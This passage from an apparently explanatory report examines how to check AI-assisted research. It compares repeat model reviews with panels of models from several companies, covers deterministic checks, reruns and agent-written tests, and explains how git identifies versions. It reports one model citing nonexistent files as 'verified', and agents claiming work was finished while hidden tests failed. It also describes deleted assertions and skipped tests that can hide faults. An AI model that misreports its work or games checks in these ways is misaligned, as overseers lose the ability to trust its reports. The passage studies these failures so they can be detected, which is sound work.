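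Agreement between readings is still weak evidence that a finding is right, because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. Dong studied this using model-written tests, some of which rejected correct programs. One rule trusted a failure only if the program also failed most of a fresh set of generated tests. Of the failures this rule kept, 12.2% came from wrong tests, compared with 12.8% for a check that needed no further model calls. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that a single practical test refuted the supposed OpenSSL flaw that more than 80 agents had endorsed.

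### Asking "are you sure?"

Asking a model "are you sure?" in the same conversation does not produce an independent second reading, because the model can see its previous answer and the question hints that the answer may be wrong. The model may correct a mistake, but it may also abandon a correct answer, as *Certainty robustness* (2026) points out.

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested how inserted statements of confidence affect four small open models working on mathematics problems. The models failed to detect their own errors while solving them. When Theron inserted a note of 10% confidence at the step containing the error, the models' rate of self-correction was 3.7 to 22.5 points higher, depending on the model, than with a note of 95% confidence. But inserting doubt at correct steps lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points.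 Expressing doubt is useful if the person knows where the mistake is, but someone asking for a review usually doesn't.

The length of the reply may matter. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) looked for signals that a small open model was about to change its answer. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, a signal that predicted whether a model would correct a wrong answer also helped to predict whether it would give up a right one. When replies could run to 1,024 tokens, the signal for corrections mostly stopped predicting whether a model would give up a right answer. This suggests that a model forced to answer briefly is partly just reacting to being challenged, though nobody has shown that the same holds for large models reviewing code.

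*More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a model reviewed work in a new session, separate from the conversation that had produced the work, and reached an F1 of 28.6%. F1 was 24.6% when the model reviewed in the original session and 21.7% when it reviewed repeatedly in that session. The 2026 study added further rounds to the new-session review. Recall rose by 8 points, but F1 fell by 7.3 points because false alarms increased faster than real findings.

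That result is compatible with the gain in F1 that Zeng and colleagues measured. They ran ten independent reviews and filtered them with a final call, whereas the later rounds here continued an existing review. F1 also gives misses and false alarms a fixed relative weight. A team that would rather check 20 false alarms than miss one serious error might still want the extra 8 points of recall.

### When another reading is worth its cost

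Another reading is worth running if:

new real faults × value of finding one > price of the reading + new false alarms × cost of checking one

A team can estimate both counts from its own records, even without an answer key. In Dong's study, exactly one of the eight readings had blocked each of 17 defective programs. Any of the eight was equally likely to be that reading, so the last one added 17 ÷ 8, or about two programs, on average. The same calculation works for any set of independent readings:

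1. Have someone check the flags and match up those that describe the same problem.
2. Count the real faults that appear in exactly one reading, and divide by the number of readings.
3. Do the same for the false alarms.

The results estimate how much the last reading added. The next reading should add slightly less on average, if the material, prompt and settings stay the same.

The full collection in Dong's study contained 110 defective and 910 correct programs that had passed the visible tests. The eighth reading found about two more defective programs and raised the false-positive rate by a little over one percentage point, which would mean about ten more correct programs flagged. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, finding each extra defect takes about an hour of checking, plus roughly 500 model calls. That is worthwhile for an error that would invalidate a paper, but not for one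 that would change nothing. If only 1% of the programs were defective, the same reading would produce more than 50 false alarms for each real defect it found.

Repeating the review until the report passes is a poor substitute for this calculation. GPT-6 Astra reviewed Dong's own study reports over several rounds of revision, and one report passed in the sixth round. When Astra reviewed that unchanged report again with a different prompt, it returned six new substantive findings. This was a single uncontrolled case, and the new prompt may have helped, but it shows that one clean review is weak evidence that a report is sound.

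Money is better spent on something other than repeat readings when the readings already agree almost completely, or when new ones keep adding false alarms without changing the confirmed faults. Mahmud recommends combining different models, or running a simulation to settle disagreements, rather than resampling the same model.

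## Does a different model find what the first one missed?

Running the same model again can't find a fault that the model misses every time. A model from another company might find it, because its developers trained it separately. But the second model also raises false alarms, and it adds little if it misses the same faults as the first.

### One team's reviews by several models

The most direct evidence comes from a software team that routinely sent its work to several models. Stone analysed 18 pieces of work, mainly code, from April to June 2026. Between two and four models reviewed each piece without seeing one another's reports. A person then reconciled the reports and kept the real findings, leaving 154 confirmed issues. The reviews used eight model versions from five companies.

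Each model first wrote a report following a 176-line template, and was then prompted to review its work more critically, check every claim and revise the report. The recall figures are for the revised reports.

| Model | Confirmed issues in the work it reviewed | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 | 64.3% | 46–79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 61.1% | 45–75% |
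| GPT-5.5 | 111 | 59.5% | 50–68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 58.1% | 43–72% |
| Qwen3.7-max | 88 | 51.1% | 41–61% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100 | 47.0% | 38–57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64 | 46.9% | 35–59% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 39 | 15.4% | 7–30% |

Gemini 3.1 was clearly the weakest of the eight models, and the team stopped using it partway through. It sometimes cited files that did not exist and labelled the evidence "verified". The other seven can't be ranked, because their intervals overlap and they reviewed different work.

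Of the 154 issues, 87 were found by only one model, 43 by two, 10 by three and 14 by four. Even Gemini found four issues that no other model did.

The Claude scores should be treated with extra caution because a Claude model helped draft the answer keys. The team checked the most important claims against the source code, but did not fully audit the record of which model found what. Claude Opus had also written some of the code it reviewed, though in a separate session. It missed two defects in that code that other companies' models caught, but it was the only model to catch two of the most serious ones. Stone draws no conclusion from this about whether models are worse at reviewing their own code.

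Stone does not report how many false alarms each model raised, so the cost of the extra findings is unknown.

#### How much the second model added

Stone also calculated how coverage grows as a team includes models from more companies. One company's models found 33.6% of the 154 issues on average, two companies' found 57.1%, and three companies' found 74.6%. All five found 100%, but only because the list consists almost entirely of issues that at least one model had reported.

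The first figure is too low because it counts issues as missed even when a company's models never reviewed the work containing them. Gemini reviewed work containing only 39 of the issues, but the other 115 count as missed. Scoring each company's models only on work they reviewed raises the average from 33.6% to about 45%. The curve therefore exaggerates the gain from adding a second company, since part of that gain comes from covering work the first company's models never saw.

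Stone's counts of shared findings allow a fairer comparison. GPT-5.5 and Qwen reviewed the same work, which contained 88 confirmed issues. GPT-5.5 found 52 and Qwen found 45. Together they found 67, so adding Qwen raised the share found from 59% to 76%. In the work that GPT-5.5 and Kimi both reviewed, which contained 100 issues, adding Kimi raised the share from 56% to 76%.

Some of these large gains might have come from any second reading, even one by the same model. In Stone, the team never ran one model twice on the same work, so the results don't show what a second GPT-5.5 report would have added.

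Low overlap between two models' reports doesn't settle the question, because a single model's reports can also differ greatly from run to run. In their study of pull requests, Zeng and colleagues found that only 36 real issues appeared in every model's reviews. When they ran one model five times, only 27 issues appeared in every run. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, since overlap depends on the number of reviews and the quality of the models, but they show that chance alone can produce a lot of disagreement.

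### Estimating what every model missed

Chao's lower bound, one of the capture-recapture formulas, uses the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how many issues they all missed. If m reviewers examined the work, f₁ issues had exactly one finder and f₂ had exactly two, then:

issues missed by all ≥ (m − 1)/m × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Suppose each reviewer has the same chance p of finding a given issue, independently of the others, though p can differ between issues. Adding up over all the issues gives the expected number with:

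- no finder: Σ (1 − p)ᵐ
- one finder: Σ m × p × (1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹
- two finders: Σ m(m − 1)/2 × p² × (1 − p)ᵐ⁻²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, once the constant factors are removed, the square of the middle sum is at most the product of the other two. Rearranging this gives the bound. The formula gives the expected number of missed issues if every issue is equally hard to find, and underestimates it if some are harder than others.

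The number of issues that every model on a panel missed can be estimated from the 87 issues found once (f₁) and the 43 found twice (f₂). The formula f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂) gives 88, which is multiplied by a half for panels of two and by three-quarters for panels of four. The estimate is therefore 44 to 66 missed issues, which would mean the panels found roughly 70% to 78% of the issues present. Stone did not make this estimate, and it is rough because it pools panels of different sizes and treats all the models as equally good.

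The two pairs above allow a small test of the formula. GPT-5.5 and Qwen had 30 issues in common, and another 37 were found by only one of them. The formula predicts that they missed 11 further issues, but the other models that reviewed the same work found 21. For GPT-5.5 and Kimi it predicts 22, and the others found 24. Both predictions were too low, which is consistent with the formula giving a lower bound.

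Several problems could move the estimate:

- **Shared blind spots make it too low.** Models that tend to miss the same issues also tend to find the same ones. This increases the number of issues with two finders and makes the search look more complete than it was.
- **Wrongly confirmed issues make it too high.** A false report that slipped past the person checking would usually come from one model. If 10 of the 87 single-finder issues were false, the estimate would fall from 44–66 to about 34–52.
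- **Recording errors can also make it too high.** If the team overlooked one model's catch, an issue with two finders would count as having one. Stone found and corrected an error of this kind.
- **Unequal reviewers can make it too high.** With two reviewers of very different ability, the formula overstates what both missed even if their misses are unrelated.

### Pooling models on programs with known faults

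Stone's data don't include a false-positive rate, but Dong's study of short programs does. Dong pooled 20 readings: eight by GPT-5.6 Terra, eight by Claude Haiku 4.5 and four by GPT-6 Astra. Dong describes the three models as separate families, though Terra and Astra both come from OpenAI.

| Readings | Defective programs blocked, of 110 | Correct programs blocked, of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Terra, eight readings | 33 (30.0%) | 24 (16.0%) |
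| Three models, 20 readings | 53 (48.2%) | 54 (36.0%) |
| Terra, eight readings, told to look beyond the visible tests | 67 (60.9%) | 55 (36.7%) |

The 12 readings by the other two models caught 20 more defective programs but also blocked 30 more correct ones. Recall rose by about 0.9 percentage points for each extra point in the false-positive rate, less than the 1.6 to 1.7 points that Dong measured for repeated readings by Terra alone.

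Adding one sentence to Terra's instructions gave higher recall than adding two more models, at almost the same false-positive rate and with fewer than half as many readings. The intervals for the two recall figures overlap, and the sentence suited this test especially well because every defective program had already passed the visible tests. Still, changing the instructions is cheap enough to try before paying for a second model.

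The pool was also less varied than 20 readings suggests, since Dong thinks Haiku's eight near-identical readings should count as roughly one.

#### Why this does not measure the effect of vendor

Haiku had written all the programs, so Dong could compare a reviewer from the same company with one from another. The same-company reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is a stronger model than Haiku, but over eight readings it blocked only 4 of the 110 defective programs, a rate 26.4 percentage points lower than Terra's. It blocked only three that Terra had missed.

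This looks like strong evidence for using another company's model, but several things differed besides the company:

- The gap depends on the decision rule. When any finding counted, not just blocking ones, Sonnet had the higher recall, and both models flagged defective programs about 1.8 times as often as correct ones.
- Terra's readings varied more than Sonnet's, which ran at temperature 0, so Terra's union recall had more room to grow. After one reading the gap was 10.1 points, not 26.4.
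- Models from the same company also differed. Over four readings Astra's recall was 11.5 points higher than Terra's, almost as large as Terra's 12.7-point lead over Haiku after eight.
- All the programs came from a Claude model. Without programs written by an OpenAI model, the study can't separate a difficulty with reviewing Claude's code from a general reluctance to block.

The temperature problem doesn't affect the results on scientific code, because Haiku ran at its default temperature there. With the task framed around one step, Terra missed 22 of the 81 defective programs in eight readings. Adding eight readings by Haiku reduced this to 19. With the original framing, the number missed fell from 10 to 7. Haiku also blocked many correct programs, so it was an inefficient way to catch three more defective ones. A better second reviewer might have caught more.

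### Does the program end up better?

Researchers can have two models each review their own work and the other's, to separate the effect of the reviewer's ability from the effect of using a different model from the writer. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft program, then had to return a final program without running any code. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether the program had improved.

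| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |

Both reviewers improved GPT-5.5's drafts. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's drafts, it broke far more programs than it fixed. In one case it replaced a working method for finding a running median with one that failed the tests.

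When reviewing Opus's drafts, GPT-5.5 and Opus each fixed three of the ten failing ones, but GPT-5.5 broke ten more working drafts than Opus did. This suggests that a reviewer from another company doesn't have a large advantage. Opus was the better reviewer of both sets of drafts, so the results fit the simpler explanation that the stronger model on these problems was also the stronger reviewer. Xiang and colleagues caution that their design can't fully separate the effect of which model reviewed which from the difference in the models' ability.

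The test also scores finding a fault and repairing it together. A reviewer that noticed a real bug but wrote a bad correction would get no credit, and one that rewrote a correct program could make it worse without reporting a specific fault. A team that asks only for a list of problems avoids the second risk, because the original program stays in place until someone checks the list.

In at least one of the 26 fixes, Opus only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading GPT-5.5's solution. Xiang and colleagues do not say how many of the fixes were like this. Any such fixes would make GPT-5.5 look worse at programming, and Opus better at finding bugs, than they were.

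For these problems, having Opus review a GPT-5.5 draft also cost nearly twice as much as having Opus write the program alone ($0.44 per problem compared with $0.23). The reviewed programs passed 89.7% of the time, and the programs Opus wrote alone passed 91.4% of the time.

### Models make many of the same mistakes

A second model helps most when its misses are unrelated to the first model's, but studies of question answering show that different models' mistakes often coincide.

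*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. In a second set of results, from 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

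After allowing for accuracy, sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points in the first set and 6.6 in the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Part of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong options are easy to mistake for the right one, and an error in the answer key makes two correct models appear to share a mistake.

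Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two good models agree often simply by being right. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

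The similarity measure is 0 for models that agree only as often as their accuracy predicts, and 1 for models that always agree. It uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with their accuracy.

Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model correct on 67%, though the Llama model was more accurate. So a reviewing model from another company can still be too lenient if it makes the same mistakes as the model it reviews.

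#### How many independent opinions a panel is worth

In 2026 several studies turned the correlation between models' errors into an effective number of judges. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, then:

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they had been independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

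Models could also agree on a wrong answer. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Stone says that when models from two companies flag the same line, it is a reliable sign of a real defect, but did not measure how often the defect was real.

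Models from different companies tend to share somewhat fewer errors than models from the same company. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Ten judges in that study were still worth only about 3.5 independent ones.

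#### Why a second opinion can still help

These studies had models vote, so several models that make the same mistake can outvote one that is right. Collecting every fault that any model reports is different, because a second model then helps whenever it finds one that the first missed.

Suppose two reviewers each find half of the faults, and their misses have correlation ρ. The share that both miss is 0.25 + 0.25 × ρ. If their misses are unrelated, they find 75% of the faults together. At the correlations in *SynthAVE*, they would find about 66% if they came from different model families and 62% if they came from the same one. Adding either second reviewer would therefore catch many more faults than using the first alone, and choosing one from a different family would add about five points. These figures are only an illustration, because the correlations come from labelling shopping products,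 which is very different from reviewing code.

Stone's counts suggest a weaker correlation in code review. If GPT-5.5 and Qwen had found issues independently, they would have shared about 27 of the 88, and they actually shared 30. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 and Kimi would have shared about 26 of the 100, and they shared 27. But the list omits issues that every model missed, which are the clearest examples of a shared blind spot, so the models look more independent than they are.

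### A second model or another reading?

No study here establishes whether reviews by different models find more than the same number of reviews by the best single model. Zeng and colleagues came close. They tried merging reviews from different models and merging repeated reviews from one model, and both methods improved F1. They do not conclude that either is better, and their highest reported F1, 23.8%, came from merging five reviews by Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

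SKEPTHICAL, the reviewer that combines models from three companies, doesn't settle the question either. It did not significantly outperform GPT-5.5 alone, even though it also had extra tools.

A fair comparison would give both approaches the same number of readings. For example, one arm could use four readings by the best model, and the other could use two by that model and two by a model from another company. The test would need to meet several conditions:

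1. Both arms review the same faulty and sound items, and the investigators know which are which without relying on a model.
2. The items come from several writers, so neither company's model is always reviewing its own work.
3. Every reading starts in a new session, and both models use settings that let their answers vary.
4. The investigators adjust each arm's threshold for flagging on separate items, until both arms wrongly flag the same share of sound ones.
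5. They then compare union recall, and repeat the test with other pairs of models.

Dong proposes two of these steps for future work: matching the sampling settings, and having each model repeat its review at several levels of severity to reach a common false-positive rate. The test would also need more faults than Dong had. Detecting a five-point difference in recall with 80% power would take roughly 500 faulty items if the two arms disagreed on 15% of them.

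Until someone runs this comparison, a second company's model is a reasonable choice if it reviews about as well as the first, especially if the first gives nearly the same report every time. A much weaker model is a poor choice because it may find few new real faults and raise many false alarms. A team can test both options on a sample of its own work by running the best model twice and the other model once, having someone check all the flags, and counting the new real faults and false alarms that each second report adds to the first.

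## Which checks should ordinary code do instead of a model?

Some questions about a piece of research don't need a model's judgement. Ordinary code can test whether a file exists or whether a table has 1,000 rows. This is called a deterministic check because it gives the same result every time on the same input.

Models can be surprisingly bad at checking basic facts about a data table, such as its number of rows. In Dong's study of tables with only 120 rows each, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67 of the 140 clean tables. For at least 48 of those, it made a claim about the number of rows or fields, a missing column or a cut-off file that the table itself contradicted.

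### How CrossAudit divides the work

In CrossAudit, the system behind Dong's studies, code shares the reviewing with the second company's model. Dong and Chen (2026), in *CrossAudit*, had already proposed the design, so the later studies test an arrangement that Dong helped to create. It works in four steps:

1. Scripts run a set of deterministic checks on the files that an agent has committed.
2. The reviewing model reads the same files and grades each of its findings as blocking or advisory.
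3. Code computes the verdict. A failed check blocks the work, whatever the model's opinion. If only the model objects, the software either blocks the work or sends it to a person, depending on a project setting.
4. Blocked work goes back to the agent for up to three revisions by default. The software refuses edits outside the files under review. It also flags deleted assertions, skipped tests and new catch-all error handlers, any of which could hide a fault without fixing it.

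Work that passes gets a receipt tied to the exact commit.

Dong and Chen do not let any model overrule a failed check, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and may share errors. A script has no training data, so it is less likely to make the same mistakes as a model. It can still have bugs, so a team should confirm that each check fails on an example that ought to fail.

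The use of ordinary code to check research is older than language models. Dong and Chen cite statcheck, a program that recomputes the statistics reported in psychology papers. CrossAudit runs similar checks before a result leaves the project, and SKEPTHICAL uses ordinary software to check equations and numbers.

### What code can check

| Check | What the code compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
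| Inputs exist | The files a result depends on, and the files in the project | The results depend on "survey_v2.csv", but the project contains only "survey.csv" |
| Units match | The unit of each quantity, and the unit the project requires | The project requires picometres, but the results are in ångströms |
| Convergence is real | The final error of a calculation, and its own stated limit | The limit is 0.001, but the final error was 0.004 |
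| Row counts reconcile | Rows read, and rows used plus rows excluded for a recorded reason | The code read 1,000 rows, used 950 and recorded 30 exclusions, so 20 are unexplained |
| Numbers have sources | Each number in the report, and a quoted passage in a named file | The report gives a mean of 52.3 and cites a line containing 53.2 |
| The analysis reruns | The output of a fresh run, and the reported result | The rerun gives 0.004, but the report gives 0.003 |

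The examples are invented. Dong's "science" settings for CrossAudit include the checks on inputs, units, convergence and sources, but not row counts or reruns. A team would have to add those two, though Dong tested rerunning separately.

The agent makes each number traceable by noting beside it a file name and the exact passage that contains the number. Code then opens the file and searches for the passage, so nobody has to trust the agent's account of what the file contains. The agent still has to choose the evidence.

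This check only matches text, so a figure of 52.3 passes if it appears in the quoted line, even when it is the median and the report calls it the mean.

### Errors that agree with each other

Dong tested the source check on 74 small packages. Each contained a correct scientific program, its inputs, a script that ran the program and wrote a log, a results file that cited the log, and a one-paragraph report that cited its sources. Dong also made a faulty copy of each package.

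In 49 of the copies, the fault made the files inconsistent. For example, two digits were swapped in the report, or a value came from a different test case. In the other 25, Dong multiplied the result by 1,000 or changed it by 5%, and wrote the same wrong value in the log, the results file and the report.

| | Inconsistent packages flagged, of 49 | Consistently wrong packages flagged, of 25 | "Clean" packages flagged, of 74 |
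|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic checks | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, four readings | 49 | 23 | 12 |

Terra's prompt included the results of the deterministic checks, so its 49 catches in the first column don't show what it would have found without them.

The checks missed all 25 consistent errors because they only compare files with one another. If the program returns 1 but the log, the results file and the report all give 1,000, the checks find no problem. They never work out the right answer, so they pass any wrong value that is the same in every file.

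The same limit applies to similar systems. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* describes a 2026 audit that compared an AI-written report's parameters, metrics and citations with the project's files and found no substantive mismatch. This doesn't show that the results in those files are right, and the report's claims still need a separate review.

Terra found most of the consistent errors by working out the answer from the code and the inputs. In one package it calculated that a measure of the difference between two probability distributions should be 1, but the report gave 1,000. Its reasoning about the fault was sound in 21 of the 23 packages it flagged, and based on wrong calculations in the other two. These programs were small enough for a model to work through by hand, and Dong warns that the result may not hold for larger ones.

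Rerunning the program is a more dependable way to get the answer, and it exposed 70 of the 74 faults. It missed the other four because their results were close to zero and the comparison used the default tolerance of a standard Python function, which accepts any difference below about 10⁻⁸ at that scale. A result of 2 × 10⁻¹² could be reported as 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is 1,000 times too large, and still pass, so the tolerance has to suit the size of the quantity.

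#### When the "clean" packages were not clean

The deterministic checks flagged none of the 74 clean packages, but Dong had required each clean package to pass those checks, and to reproduce its reported value when rerun, before any model read it. This result therefore gives little idea of how many false alarms such checks would raise in ordinary work.

Eight of Terra's 12 flags were for accidental defects that the scripts had not tested for. In nine packages, the report stated that the program had run on the inputs in a particular file, but the inputs were written into the command that called the program. Terra flagged seven of the nine for this. It also flagged two packages, including one of those seven, for describing a quantity as having no unit when the code's documentation gave one.

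In an earlier pilot, Terra pointed out another mistake. The reports described a run, but the package had no script for it. Dong added the script and discarded the pilot readings.

### Checking data against its documentation

For the data study, Dong took 280 samples of 120 rows each from four public tables of physical measurements, such as the strength of concrete. Each sample came with a data card, which gives the meaning and unit of every column and sometimes its permitted range. Half of the samples were clean, and the other half each had one of seven faults, with 20 samples for each fault.

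Before building the samples, Dong used the cards to write a validator, a script that checks for impossible values, duplicated rows and similar problems. The table shows how many faulty samples the validator flagged and how many more Terra caught in four readings. Some counts are calculated from Dong's totals.

| Fault | Faulty samples | Flagged by the validator | Added by Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
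| Negated values, duplicated rows, −999 in place of a measurement, or rounding | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Mixed units or swapped columns | 40 | 12 | 20 |
| Shuffled values in the column to be predicted | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 140 | 92 | 20 |

Terra flagged 65 faulty samples in all, most of which the validator also flagged. Together they flagged 112 of the 140 faulty samples (80.0%). The validator flagged no clean samples, and Terra flagged 4 of 140 (2.9%), each time with a request for fuller column descriptions.

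The validator caught every fault it was designed to catch. It also caught a wrong unit or a swapped column when the change produced an obviously impossible value. Terra was better at catching faults that only became clear from comparing columns. In one sample, the radii of three atoms had a range of 135 picometres, but their mean was given as 1.6. Terra pointed out that this was impossible. The mean was actually in ångströms. Terra identified the actual fault in 18 of the 20 samples it added.

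Neither found the shuffled values, which look wrong only when compared with the rest of their row. If the team had kept the original table, code could easily find them by comparing the two tables row by row.

The validator's 65.7% recall depends heavily on which faults the test included. Dong chose both the faults and the rules, and real data may go wrong in ways that nobody thought to write a rule for. Early versions of the study's own materials had such problems. One card and its data file used different names for the same column, and the data files were outside the part of the project that Terra was supposed to review.

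### A join that loses 100 people

Suppose a study has survey scores for 1,000 people in one file and their regions in another. The 100 people at one site have IDs that begin with a zero, but the second file is missing those zeros. An agent joins the files by ID and keeps only the people who appear in both, which leaves 900. It then reports a mean score of 50.0.

The 100 missing people had a mean score of 70, so the correct mean is:

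(900 × 50 + 100 × 70) ÷ 1,000 = 52.0

The agent's report first gives the number of people as 1,000, but the log it cites gives 900. In a second version, the agent has copied 900 into the log, the results file and the report.

| Check | Report gives 1,000, log gives 900 | Every file gives 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Input files exist | Passes | Passes |
| The mean matches its source | Passes | Passes |
| The number of people matches its source | Fails | Passes |
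| Rows in the original survey file match rows used plus recorded exclusions | Fails | Fails |
| The saved code gives the same mean again | Passes | Passes |

The mean passes its source check in both versions because the results file contains 50.0. The rerun passes because the same code drops the same 100 people again.

Only the row count catches both versions, because the code counts the rows in the original file itself. It finds 1,000 rows, but the agent used only 900 and recorded no exclusions. A check that only compared the counts written in the log and the report would have passed once the agent copied 900 into both.

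The better version can still fail. If the join lost 100 people and duplicated 100 others, the total would still be 1,000, so counting distinct IDs is safer. If the agent replaced the original file with the shorter one, the code would have nothing to compare it with. If the agent recorded the 100 people as deliberate exclusions because they had "no region", the numbers would add up, and a person would have to decide whether the exclusion was reasonable.

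This kind of check would probably have exposed the missing data in the METR team's draft figure much sooner.

### Rerunning an analysis

A rerun is most informative on a clean machine, because the agent's machine may have software that the agent did not list. In 2025, *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* proposed testing a project by running it in a new environment with only the software and instructions that the agent supplied.

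*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) compared the software packages that three coding agents listed with the ones their programs actually used, across 1,000 projects in four programming languages. The agents left out packages the code needed and listed others it did not, and ordinary tests of the program's behaviour did not reveal these mistakes. For identical tasks, agreement between different agents' lists was as low as 7%.

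A Python project that lists only pandas, a common data-analysis package, also installs at least five other packages. Unless someone records the version of every package, a later rerun may use different software and give a different answer.

Rerunning saved code is different from asking an agent to redo the analysis. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models the same task 480 times in total, varying the prompt format and temperature and repeating each combination ten times. The task was to combine 12 years of records on public appointments in New Brunswick, identify reappointments and run a regression.

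The same model with the same prompt and settings often produced different estimates, even at temperature 0. The estimated slopes varied in size and sign. Most runs found no significant relationship, as the human analyst had, but a few could have led a reader to conclude there was one.

Most of the differences came from how the models prepared the data. They sorted the records differently, which changed which appointment they treated as a person's first. They also handled missing department names differently, and some left out whole files. Each script could produce the same result every time it ran, but that result could still differ from those of the other scripts.

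A rerun therefore tests whether the result follows from the saved code, while a fresh analysis gives some idea of how much the result depends on choices the instructions left open. Cui and Alexander recommend running several independent analyses with models from at least two companies. Their study used only one task, and the models could not look at errors and correct their code, which an agent would normally do.

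A new analysis can also be wrong. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* describes a 2026 project in which language models reanalysed published studies from the original data. It warns that the new code may contain errors and that the models may misunderstand the original researchers' decisions. When the new result differs from the published one, someone still has to find out why.

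### Tests that an agent writes for itself

Agents often write their own tests and report that the work is finished once those tests pass. The tests are deterministic, but the agent chose the expected answers, so if it misunderstood the task, it may have put the same mistake into both the program and the tests.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this matters. They collected faulty programs from five models, left out those with the most obvious faults, and asked the models to write tests. They counted a fault as detected only if the faulty program failed a test that a correct program passed.

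A model's tests detected about 14% of the faults when it wrote them after the faulty program in the same conversation, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone. Neither the number of tests nor the share of the code they ran explained the difference.

Showing a model the code caused a similar drop even in a new conversation, and adding the task description to the code helped very little. The models probably wrote tests for what the program did instead of what it was supposed to do, so it is better to write the tests from the analysis plan before the code exists. That won't be enough on its own, because even these tests missed three quarters of the faults, though Konstantinou and colleagues had deliberately kept the harder ones.

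Passing tests are also weak evidence that code is correct in larger projects. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents series of 20 requests, each building on the agent's earlier work, and checked the code with hidden tests after every request. In 59% of the requests that failed the hidden tests, the agent had run tests beforehand and they had all passed.

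In a separate sample from five models, the agent's last test run had passed for 78% of the failed requests and 73% of the successful ones, so whether the agent's tests passed was almost no help in telling good work from bad.

New work can break old work. In one project, three features already worked separately after an earlier request, and GPT-5.6 had to make them work together. It did so, ran the project's 41 application tests, which all passed, and reported that it had finished. But two of the features no longer worked on their own, and the tests available to the agent did not check for that.

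In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents rarely went back to check earlier stages, and in about 95% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the error. A team should therefore keep the checks from every accepted step and run all of them after each change.

Agents can often repair a fault once an outside check reports it. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, telling agents that verification had failed and letting them try one repair raised the share of series completed from 51% to 59%. It also made them somewhat more likely to break something that had worked. For two of the models, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as simply rejecting the work three times. In the join example, "1,000 rows read, 900 used, no exclusions recorded" would be much more useful than "check failed".

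## What should version control and an audit trail record?

A check covers only the version of the files it was run on. If an agent changes one line of an analysis after the tests pass, the new version is untested, even though the project looks the same. Anyone who relies on the check later needs to know which version passed and how it was produced. Version-control software such as git keeps the versions separate, and an audit trail records who or what did each step, with which inputs.

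### How git identifies a version

Git stores each commit as a snapshot of the project's files and labels it with a hash, a string of 40 characters that it calculates in three layers:

1. Each file gets a hash based on its contents. A file that contains only the word "hello" and a line break gets a hash beginning ce01362 on every computer, and changing one letter gives a completely different hash.
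2. Each folder gets a hash based on the names and hashes of the files inside it.
3. The commit gets a hash based on the top folder's hash, the author, the date, the message and the hash of the parent commit, which is the snapshot just before it.

Because each commit's hash depends on its parent's, changing one number in an old commit's data file changes that commit's hash and every later one. Someone who wrote down the latest hash beforehand can detect the change with a single comparison. If nobody outside the project has that hash, whoever controls the repository can rewrite the whole history and leave it looking consistent.

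A commit's author name and date are weaker evidence than its contents. Git takes the name and date from the settings and clock of the computer that made the commit, so an agent can commit under someone else's name unless the project requires signed commits.

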